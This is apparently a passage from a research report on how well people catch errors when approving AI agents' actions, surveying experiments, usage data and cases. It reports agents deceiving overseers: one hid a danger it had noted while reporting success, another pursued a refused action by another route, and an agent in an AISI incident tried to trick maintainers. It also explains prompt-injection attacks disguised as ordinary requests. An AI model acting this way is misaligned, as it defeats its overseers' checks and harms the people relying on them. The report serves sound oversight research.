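The comparison with the automated check calls for more caution because, for this test, Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked or how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Without these false-alarm rates, nobody can work out how well either could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming every step, but points out that the check still let through 11% of the commands. He would also like independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt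 injection.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how closely a wrong action resembled the right one while keeping the possible harm and the number of prompts the same, though several came close to doing so.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, every participant judged the same number of requests. Some violations were evident from the proposed action, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, while others could be recognized only from earlier steps. With the full log, participants approved 25% of the evident violations and 36% of those that depended on history. With the best screen, they approved 18% and 28%. A gap of about ten points would be expected if people are more likely to approve violations that look like correct actions. But the gap rests on 40 and 80 judgements per screen, and the two groups of violations used different scenarios that the researchers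 did not match for severity.

Yan also kept the number of prompts the same for everyone who approved each action. Of these participants, 88% approved one unrequested action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Between 21% and 35% approved each of the other six, which included reading private messages and deleting an old timesheet. The call may have won more approval because it resembles the requested work, as it looks like a natural part of arranging a trip. It is also nearly harmless, so participants may have noticed that nobody had asked for it and been glad of it anyway.

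Severity can also confound the comparison in the opposite direction. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which researchers had deliberately altered. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If an experimenter planted subtle and obvious errors without controlling their size, the subtle ones would therefore probably be less harmful, and the experimenter could not tell whether subtlety or severity had affected the reviewers.

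Two experiments on other kinds of AI output each use part of the design. Anthis and colleagues controlled how often an AI tool failed and the difficulty of the tasks it failed on, but did not test whether people noticed the failures. Wen and colleagues' reading task is the cleanest test of resemblance so far, because only the argument for each wrong answer changed. But its readers judged arguments about a passage rather than approving actions in the middle of other work.

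The supplier payment would suit the missing experiment. Every wrong request would send the same $48,200 to a thief, so the harm would not vary. In one version, the prompt would show an account in a country where the supplier has never done business. In the other, the account would be at the supplier's usual bank, with a number two digits different from the real one. Both prompts would give the full account number, and the supplier's record would be one click away. Each reviewer would handle the same number of requests, all correct except one at a random position.

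Logging which reviewers opened the supplier's record would help separate those who never checked it from those who checked and were still convinced. The share of correct payments that reviewers rejected would give the false-alarm rate.

The number of reviewers needed would depend on how attentive they were. If they examined 14% of requests, the model above predicts miss rates of 86% and 94%, and the experiment would need around 200 people per version for a good chance of detecting the difference. If they examined 90%, the predicted rates are 10% and 64%, and about ten people per version would be enough. A small study of busy reviewers could therefore easily find no difference even if resemblance had a strong effect on everyone who examined the requests. Interrupting some reviewers with other work while letting others concentrate would measure the effects of inattention and resemblance on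 the same errors.

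## Experiments with harmful instructions that read like ordinary tasks

Luck partly determines whether an agent's accidental mistake looks correct, but an attacker can choose a harmful action because it looks correct. The best-studied way to do this is prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as a kind of social engineering. Like a scam email, it relies on deception, but its first target is an AI system instead of a person.

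### From an email to an approval prompt

In the supplier payment example, the billing agent finds the forged email while doing what the company asked, so it treats the change of account as part of the job. The approval prompt may show the proposed payment but not the email, so the reviewer sees no sign that an outsider was involved.

Agents are vulnerable to this because language models don't firmly separate instructions from other text. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model receives the developer's instructions and any outside text together and predicts what comes next. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which someone typed database commands into a form on a website. Developers can prevent that by keeping the commands separate from the form's contents.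 Language models have no equivalent safeguard, so David C thinks it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection completely. OpenAI wrote in the same month that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025).

### Why filters and reviewers have little to notice

Early attacks often told the model to disregard its instructions. A filter can look for such phrases, but attackers can reword them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that filters for incoming text usually do not catch the most developed ones. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that looked like a friendly follow-up to a work meeting and succeeded in half of the tests.

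OpenAI compares catching such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter can't identify the forged supplier email by its wording, because a genuine notice that the supplier had changed banks would read much the same.

The reviewer has a similar problem, but with the action instead of the text. An attacker could write an email in ordinary language that requests something bizarre, such as sending the whole customer list to a stranger, and a clear approval prompt would make the error visible. An attacker could also use crude wording to request a payment that looks ordinary. To get past both the filter and the reviewer, the attacker therefore needs ordinary wording and an ordinary action.

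Six national cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe similar scenarios in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one, a malicious insider gives a software-update agent a "seemingly innocuous prompt" to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. In another, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because they record the actions of a trusted agent, and this delays detection. Someone checking the actions afterwards could therefore mistake them for legitimate ones, just as someone checking beforehand could.

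These scenarios are invented, and neither includes a person who approves each action. They show what the agencies worry about, but not how often such events happen. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Both David C and OpenAI recommend limiting what a deceived agent can do. David C relays an idea from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an agent reading an outsider's text should have only that outsider's permissions. Under that rule, a billing agent reading a stranger's email could not change where the money goes.

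OpenAI makes the user one of its last defences. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, the system either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also advises users to check confirmation requests carefully. OpenAI says these cases are rare because the model usually refuses first. But some of the requests that reach the user come from attacks that have already fooled the agent, and those attacks may be more convincing than average.

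### How often attacks get past the agent

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave no hint of it in its final reply.

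The researchers chose harmful actions that fit the kind of work the user had asked for. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to look for urgent emails, and the attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, an agent asked to fix a bug adds a hidden security hole.

Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 140 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. But participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom know so much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning turned off, and newer models have since replaced them.

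The competition shows that attackers can make agents take harmful actions that fit the task. It doesn't show whether such actions are harder to catch than unrelated ones, because every scenario used actions that fit the task. The researchers leave that comparison to future work. Software judged whether the final reply concealed the attack, so the competition didn't test whether a person would have been fooled.

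A smaller test shows how much the risk depends on the agent and its safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several coding agents. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Automated check on actions | 0% |
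| Anthropic's latest models at the time | No additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated review of actions | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

If two companies had equally good reviewers but used different agents, one could face many more injected actions than the other.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact ranking. Anthropic paid for the test and sells one of the products. OpenAI released a new version of its automated review before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect the agents to a browser, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. The attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. This might have made them more effective against newer Claude models than against a rival's, but Anthropic might also have trained its newer models to resist similar attacks.

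The ten runs of a scenario are also not independent, so even with no successes in 72 scenarios, the true share of similar scenarios that are open to attack could still be as high as about 4%. No people took part, so the test measures how often a harmful action would reach a reviewer, but not what the reviewer would do.

### Whether people notice a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an attack has corrupted their agent's work. They recruited 303 people online, nearly nine in ten of whom had a degree. Each participant worked with an agent on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing ways to travel.

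The researchers planted an attack in every task. In the hiring task, hidden text in a CV inflated one candidate's qualifications. In the travel task, a doctored description of one ride-booking tool made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare. In the email task, the agent sent private information to an attacker and then deleted the evidence.

Participants received one of three kinds of warning: a static notice at the start, a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. After each task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

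| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues report that far fewer, 2.7%, correctly identified the attack. That figure seems to apply to the static notice, since they give 17.2% for the interrupting alert.

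The low rate with the alert is the most worrying result. The alert appeared because the output was suspicious, but three-quarters of the answers still reported nothing odd. A real product would probably do worse, because it would miss some attacks and interrupt people over harmless output.

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The rate of noticing the attack rose from 6.3% with the static notice to 40% with the alert when the agent wrote cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web. The rate rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much effort checking took. The attack on the cover letters left an oddly spelled word that any reader could see, but participants could recognise the inflated fare only by finding out the real one.

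One would expect this if an interruption makes people look but can't give them evidence they don't have. However, judging from the percentages, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

Participants who found the agent's output inconsistent with what they expected noticed a problem 24.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the others. The two answers may partly measure the same thing, since someone who had spotted a problem would naturally rate the output as inconsistent. The difference therefore may not be direct evidence that people scrutinize output less when it looks right.

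Technical professionals noticed anything wrong slightly less often than other participants did, whichever kind of warning they saw. In one task, the agent recommended a malicious software package with a name very similar to that of a genuine package. None of the technical professionals noticed anything wrong, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and take its process for granted. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

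Warnings could also backfire. Participants who missed the attack often said they trusted agents more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One of them, an IT professional, said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

Participants were trying to finish a task, and nobody asked them to approve the agent's actions one at a time, so these rates don't measure how often people miss attacks when answering approval prompts. In the email task, a prompt showing the private information and its recipient before the message went out might have revealed the attack. The results probably apply more to people who check an agent's work at the end than to people who approve each step.

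Participants also reported for themselves whether they had noticed the attack, and an answer of "unsure" may have reflected a vague doubt. The researchers do not report how often people said "yes" or "unsure" about uncorrupted work, so there is no false-alarm rate. The warnings may have made participants more willing to express doubt about anything, but the rise in correct explanations from 2.7% to 17.2% suggests that the alert also helped some of them find the attack.

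The paper gives conflicting group sizes. Its text puts roughly 100 people in each warning group, but its results list 183, 60 and 60. With either set, the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance, but the improvement over the static notice is probably too large for that.

### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

Websites can mislead agents without hidden instructions. Dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data, are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. They work partly by looking like a normal step in the task.

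Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites with one such design each. Twenty-two people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recording of the agent and could let it continue or skip it if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

Tang and colleagues say that people were less likely to fall for the design in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. Their published rates show an improvement in only ten tasks, with a tie at 100% in four and worse results in two. The comparison is with people working alone, so some of the improvement may come from Operator itself.

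In an earlier phase of the study, Operator worked without a supervisor. It avoided the deceptive design in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. When people supervised Operator, they avoided the design at least 91% of the time in each of those 11 tasks, but did much worse in the five where it had asked for help.

| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
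|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

If the recordings showed the same behaviour, these were the tasks in which the person had to decide. Supervision helped in four of the five, but an approval step would still have let through between 18% and 75% of the harmful choices.

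The results also fit the idea that ordinary-looking traps are harder to avoid. People supervising the agent never fell for false urgency or attempts to shame them, which are fairly easy to recognise. But several participants accepted the unnecessary registration as normal, and one remarked that some websites require an account before users can post. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, and some designs took more work to avoid than others, so the study can't isolate the effect of looking ordinary.

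Supervision also had drawbacks. People focused mainly on what the agent had selected and overlooked the rest of the page. They reported noticing no deceptive design in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Some felt they had lost control over decisions they wanted to make themselves.

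Supervisors could therefore avoid more traps while recognising fewer of them. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping early works well in an experiment where it has no downside, but someone who needs the task done would probably be more reluctant to stop.

### Harm that no single screen shows

An action can also look correct because the evidence against it is spread over several pages. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) tested agents on 600 computer tasks of this kind. In its main example, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40°C, and another shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. The request is legitimate, every page is truthful and nobody is attacking the agent, but the booking could harm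 her.

The researchers compared this with a version in which the user's request stated the danger in one sentence. They tested ten setups of general-purpose models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. These agents carried out the harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs when only the pages revealed it, and in 1.1% to 22.0% when the request stated it.

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused the harm in at most 3.6% of runs. The rates were low partly because three of the five setups often failed to finish tasks, completing only 24% to 66% of nearly identical harmless ones.

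The agents that caused harm had nearly always opened the page with the fact that showed the task was harmful. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, those with reasoning turned on recommended stopping in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. One DeepSeek model stated the conflict in its reasoning in at least 81% of the runs where it went on to cause harm. It then usually reported success without mentioning the danger. A person who read its full reasoning could have found the warning, but the final report would have looked like one from a successful task.

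Agents heeded a warning much less often when they read it in an email on the screen than when the same sentence was in the user's request. This is the opposite of prompt injection, in which agents obey outside text that they should ignore.

Asking the agent at the last minute whether an action should go ahead did not help much. The researchers tested this with one DeepSeek model, which they stopped on the page before the final confirmation. Harmful confirmations fell by only 5 points without reasoning and 12 points with it. The model said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful cases when the fact about the person was on the site it was using, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read that fact earlier in an email.

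People have the same difficulty if they see only part of the evidence. Human annotators who saw single pages flagged two of 144 pages from harmful tasks and three of 144 from harmless ones, so they could not tell the two kinds apart. When two annotators judged whole tasks, they never chose to carry out a harmful one as asked, and they approved 71 of 72 harmless ones. These were deliberate judgements by people with no other work to do, so they don't predict how a busy reviewer would perform. But even a careful reviewer is in the same position as the single-page annotators if the approval prompt shows only the final booking page. She would need to see the water temperature and the medical advice together to catch the error.

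## Usage data, interviews and recorded mistakes from real work

An experimenter can plant an error and count how many people approve it. In ordinary work nobody marks the wrong actions beforehand, so a company can count approvals but usually can't count how many of them were mistakes. Usage data, interviews and records of past mistakes provide some of that missing information. They come from people with real projects and money at stake, which most of the experiments lacked.

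### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to take an action. The company thinks many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If nearly all the proposed actions are fine, a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prompts propose a wrong action. Three very different reviewers could each approve 970.

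| Reviewer | Wrong actions refused (of 20) | Correct actions refused (of 980) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 20 | 10 | 0% |
| Catches half the errors | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Refuses at random | About 1 | About 29 | 97% |

At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 proposed actions, so if 100 of those actions are wrong, users approve at least 70 errors. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the proposed actions are wrong, and if errors are rare enough, users could approve 97% of actions whether they review them very carefully or not at all. The company's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, because everyone in it saw a command that the experimenters knew to be dangerous.

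*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. The rate may have risen to 97% because the agent now proposes fewer bad actions or because the group of people who still answer prompts keeps changing, rather than because people have become less careful. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

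The 97% approval rate excludes actions that never produce a prompt. If people write rules that automatically approve commands they always accept, the remaining prompts should be less routine, which makes the rate more worrying. But the people most impatient with prompts have presumably switched them off, so those who still answer them may be more careful than average. Anthropic's figures don't show which effect is larger.

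The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code offers, so they clearly don't accept everything it proposes. Plans leave much more room for taste than commands do, and a user may reject a sound one because she prefers a different design or has just realised what she forgot to ask for. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because no work has started. The 39% suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they review plans 13 times as carefully as commands, or how many bad plans they catch.

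### Browser warnings in 2013

Computer security researchers once had a similar debate about browser warnings, which many believed people ignored. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a field study of more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate, but 70.2% of Chrome's.

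One likely reason for the variation is that certificate warnings were often false alarms caused by harmless but badly configured sites. Repetition may also have contributed, since Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site while Chrome showed the warning again. The two browsers had different users, so the comparison can't isolate either cause. But it is good evidence that people respond differently to different warnings, and that a high click-through rate for one kind doesn't mean they will ignore every kind.

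The study is less reassuring about errors that look correct. Akhawe and Felt measured how people respond to a visible sign of danger, since a browser shows a warning only after it has found a reason for suspicion. Many of an agent's approval prompts, however, look the same whether or not the action is harmful.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

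Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which an automated check reviewed the actions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

Both figures are shares of the sessions that the safety systems flagged, so neither is a rate for ordinary use. Suppose people ran equally many sessions in each mode, and 63 in each did serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the figures would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the systems flagged sessions because the automated check had blocked an action. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag, and the distortion could equally be in the other direction.

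Users also chose the mode themselves. Someone working on a live database may have preferred to approve every command, while someone with a disposable prototype may have left approval to the automated check. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm because they offered more opportunities for it. Session length probably has the opposite effect, since automatic sessions tend to run longer and so give the agent more chances to do damage. All the users had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and they may not be typical of companies with sensitive code.

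Another problem with treating the 6.3% as a failure of human review is that a session with manual approval can include commands nobody saw, because the user had written a rule allowing them. The automatic mode does not apply the broadest of these rules. Part of the gap may therefore come from commands that were checked in automatic mode but not in manual sessions.

The comparison is reasonable evidence that serious, unrequested harm occurs in sessions that rely on manual approval, but much weaker evidence about how well people judge the prompts they see. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the harmful commands looked ordinary, though its grading model could have scored this the same way it scored severity.

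### What people say they check

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at only part of a request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). One interviewee felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

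These answers probably overstate how careful the respondents are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, although fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers also recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums, and these volunteers may care more about permissions than most users do.

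About 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Two-thirds were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, which holds the operating system on most Windows computers, and said they would rather do any justified deletion themselves.

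Those habits would probably save the production database in the earlier example but do much less to stop the wrong supplier payment. The company expects to pay the invoice, and the agent's task is to pay it. The reviewer may look harder because money is leaving the company, but she still has to think of checking the bank account. People seem to rely largely on warning signs that are missing when an error looks correct.

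An agent can cause problems even after a sensible approval. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Refusing one action may not stop the agent from pursuing the same approach, so a reviewer can catch an error and still end up with the result she tried to prevent.

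People can also check the work afterwards. Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.9% said they review the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% said they check its trace or logs. But among the 107 who answered the later questions, 42.1% said they sometimes cut back on reading the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or the amount of it. An interviewee who had three hours to deliver some code described not reading it at all: "And then later I test it, it worked, ship it".

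### Passing tests as proof

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers often took passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. One said that test results were easier to review than the code itself. Another would treat the code as "a complete black box" if a person took full responsibility for the tests.

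This is a sensible way to work if the tests are good, as several of the developers said. But the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the available tests, and an agent that writes its own tests may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

Some developers compared the agent's changes with its explanation of them. One glanced at both and was satisfied if they matched. This would catch an agent that misreports its changes, but not one that misreads the request and accurately describes the wrong solution. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, which is reassuring only if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

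Developers also tended to trust the agent most where they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. The feature may well have been fine, but asking for more diligence would achieve little, because the developer was by their own account "not a judge of Go".

Developers seem to have checked the agent's work more carefully when they thought the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code for serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations whose design didn't matter.

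Dhanorkar and colleagues studied mainly heavy users, and 12 of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers. Participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to check the result at the end instead of watching the agent work. People who now hand over a day's work at a time probably can't read every line, so they may depend on tests even more.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

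Interviewees can describe their habits, but they rarely remember exactly what was on the screen when they approved a mistake. Litigation can supply that detail. On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics maker Revlon, but it sent them roughly $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money. No AI was involved, but three people had approved the transaction, and the trial judge made detailed findings about what each of them believed. The Second Circuit drew on those findings in its opinion on the later appeal, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

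Citibank administered the loan, receiving Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Some lenders were moving to a different loan that day, and the bank's software, Flexcube, had no simple way to handle this. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then divert the principal (the sum borrowed) to an internal Citibank account. If they did this correctly, only the interest would leave the bank.

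The screen listed parts of the transaction under terse labels, each with a box to tick and a space for an account number. To keep the principal inside the bank, the operator had to enter the internal account under PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. He filled in only PRINCIPAL. The bank's manual gave the correct instruction, but the entry looked right to anyone who didn't know it, because the principal was supposed to go to the internal account and the PRINCIPAL field contained that account's number.

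The operator was a contractor in India. A second contractor there checked his entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware approved it, noting that the principal was going to the internal account. All three believed the one field was enough. The software then displayed a warning that funds would be "sent out of the bank" and a prompt to continue, but didn't show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, a correct entry would presumably have produced the same warning.

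Inattention does not explain this mistake well. The manager's note shows that he had considered where the principal was going and reached the wrong conclusion. When the bank discovered the payment the next day, its staff at first suspected a software fault, so they apparently still thought the entry was correct.

The case also shows that extra reviewers can add little when they share a mistaken belief, since Citibank's three reviewers were effectively no better than one at catching this error.

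Someone who knew the rule would have seen the two empty fields and stopped. A better screen could have alerted people who didn't know it. If the warning had read "$900 million will leave the bank", the staff would probably have noticed the mistake, because they expected to send less than a hundredth of that.

The payment looked right to many of its recipients too. The transfers matched, to the cent, what Revlon owed them, and lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it. The trial judge found that they had reasonably believed the repayment was deliberate. The Second Circuit reversed the decision in September 2022, partly because it thought the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have made enquiries, such as Revlon's serious financial trouble and the lack of any notice of early repayment. Even with the full record, judges disagreed about how suspicious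 the payment should have seemed. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### Invented court citations

Fabricated legal citations are much easier to check than Citibank's entry was, even though language models give the invented cases realistic names and reference numbers. The first prominent example was a 2023 lawsuit in New York against the airline Avianca. A lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied existed, and accepted its answer that the case was real. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

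Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based lawyer and researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about such material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. A separate UK count, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

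The total has tripled in less than ten months. More people are using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, so carelessness hasn't necessarily tripled too. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated text, or how many fake citations people removed in time, so the database can't provide a miss rate.

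Recorded mistakes show that people regularly submit errors that a quick search would have exposed. In many of these cases, probably nobody checked. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer received a brief with invented authorities at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined two other lawyers but not him. A reviewer who receives a document that late may have little chance of catching even an error that is easy to check.

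Other fabrications take more work to detect. Robert (2026) explains in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database also covers material besides citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that in September 2026 the state's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. A reader would have to compare the appeal with the trial record to catch this.

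In court, the opposing side usually has a strong reason to find mistakes. Most approval steps lack this check. When someone approves an agent's payment, for example, there is usually no opponent. The check can also fail in court. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case in November 2025, the court remarked that no opponent was able to point out the fake citations, according to Charlotin's database.

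### A harmful code change that a reviewer refused

Cases where the reviewer succeeds are harder to find. *Incident Report*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes one from a cyber-security test in July 2026. An agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source software project and tried to deceive the people responsible for approving it. A human maintainer spotted the problem and refused the change.

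This is encouraging, because the reviewer was facing an active attempt to win approval. But open-source maintainers receive proposals from strangers and have good reason to be suspicious. Someone who approves an action by her own agent has usually asked for the work herself, so she starts with much less reason for doubt. AISI also didn't treat the outcome as proof that human review is dependable, because in several cases during the incident the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

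The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some of the models' safety filters, and it says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. One refusal under those conditions shows that a reviewer can catch a deliberately disguised error, but not how often reviewers do so.

The case became public in an unusual way, through an investigation that AISI began after its own security monitoring detected data leaving a test system. Without that alert, the refusal might have gone unnoticed among the other rejected proposals on a software project's website.

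### Which mistakes get recorded

For an approved mistake to become a known case, it has to get past the reviewer and then come to light. Errors that look correct are more likely to do the first and may be less likely to do the second. With invented numbers, the effect on the record could look like this:

| | Visible errors | Convincing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach a reviewer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
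| Errors the reviewer approves | 100 | 600 |
| Approved errors that someone later discovers | 90 | 60 |

Convincing errors make up 86% of the errors that reviewers approved, but nobody discovered 540 of the convincing ones. Visible errors make up 60% of the 150 known cases, so anyone who studied only those cases would wrongly conclude that visible errors cause most failures of review.

The severity of an error also affects whether anyone discovers it. Citibank could hardly overlook a $900 million error. A supplier who never receives $48,200 will eventually complain, but a customer who pays $3 too much may never notice. Serious mistakes are also more likely to end up in court or in the news. Known cases would therefore tend to make reviewers seem especially likely to approve the most harmful errors, even if they missed large and small ones equally often.

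Most of the errors that reviewers catch are missing from these records too. A lawyer who looks up a fake case and deletes it has no reason to tell anyone, and a programmer who refuses a bad command carries on working. Software may log her refusal, but the log won't show whether the command was wrong. Case records can reveal how a particular approval failed, often in more detail than an experiment can. But to estimate how often approvals fail, an organisation would have to thoroughly check a random sample of approved actions, including those nobody has complained about.

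## Studies that measure both harm and how often errors are missed

To find out whether the errors that reviewers approve are more harmful than the ones they catch, researchers have to record both how severe each error was and whether a reviewer caught it. Few studies do this. None of them shows that reviewers approve severe errors at a higher rate than mild ones, and the little direct evidence points slightly the other way.

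### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of approval steps often run three claims together:

- Convincing errors make up most of what reviewers approve.
- Reviewers often approve severe errors.
- Reviewers approve severe errors more often than mild ones.

An invented set of 200 errors shows how they can come apart.

| Type of error | Errors | Miss rate | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
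| Convincing and mild | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| Convincing and severe | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Visible and mild | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Visible and severe | 60 | 20% | 12 |

In this example, reviewers approve 28 of the 80 severe errors (35%) and 72 of the 120 mild ones (60%). The rate is lower for severe errors because most of them are easy to see. Of the 100 errors that reviewers approve, 80 are convincing.

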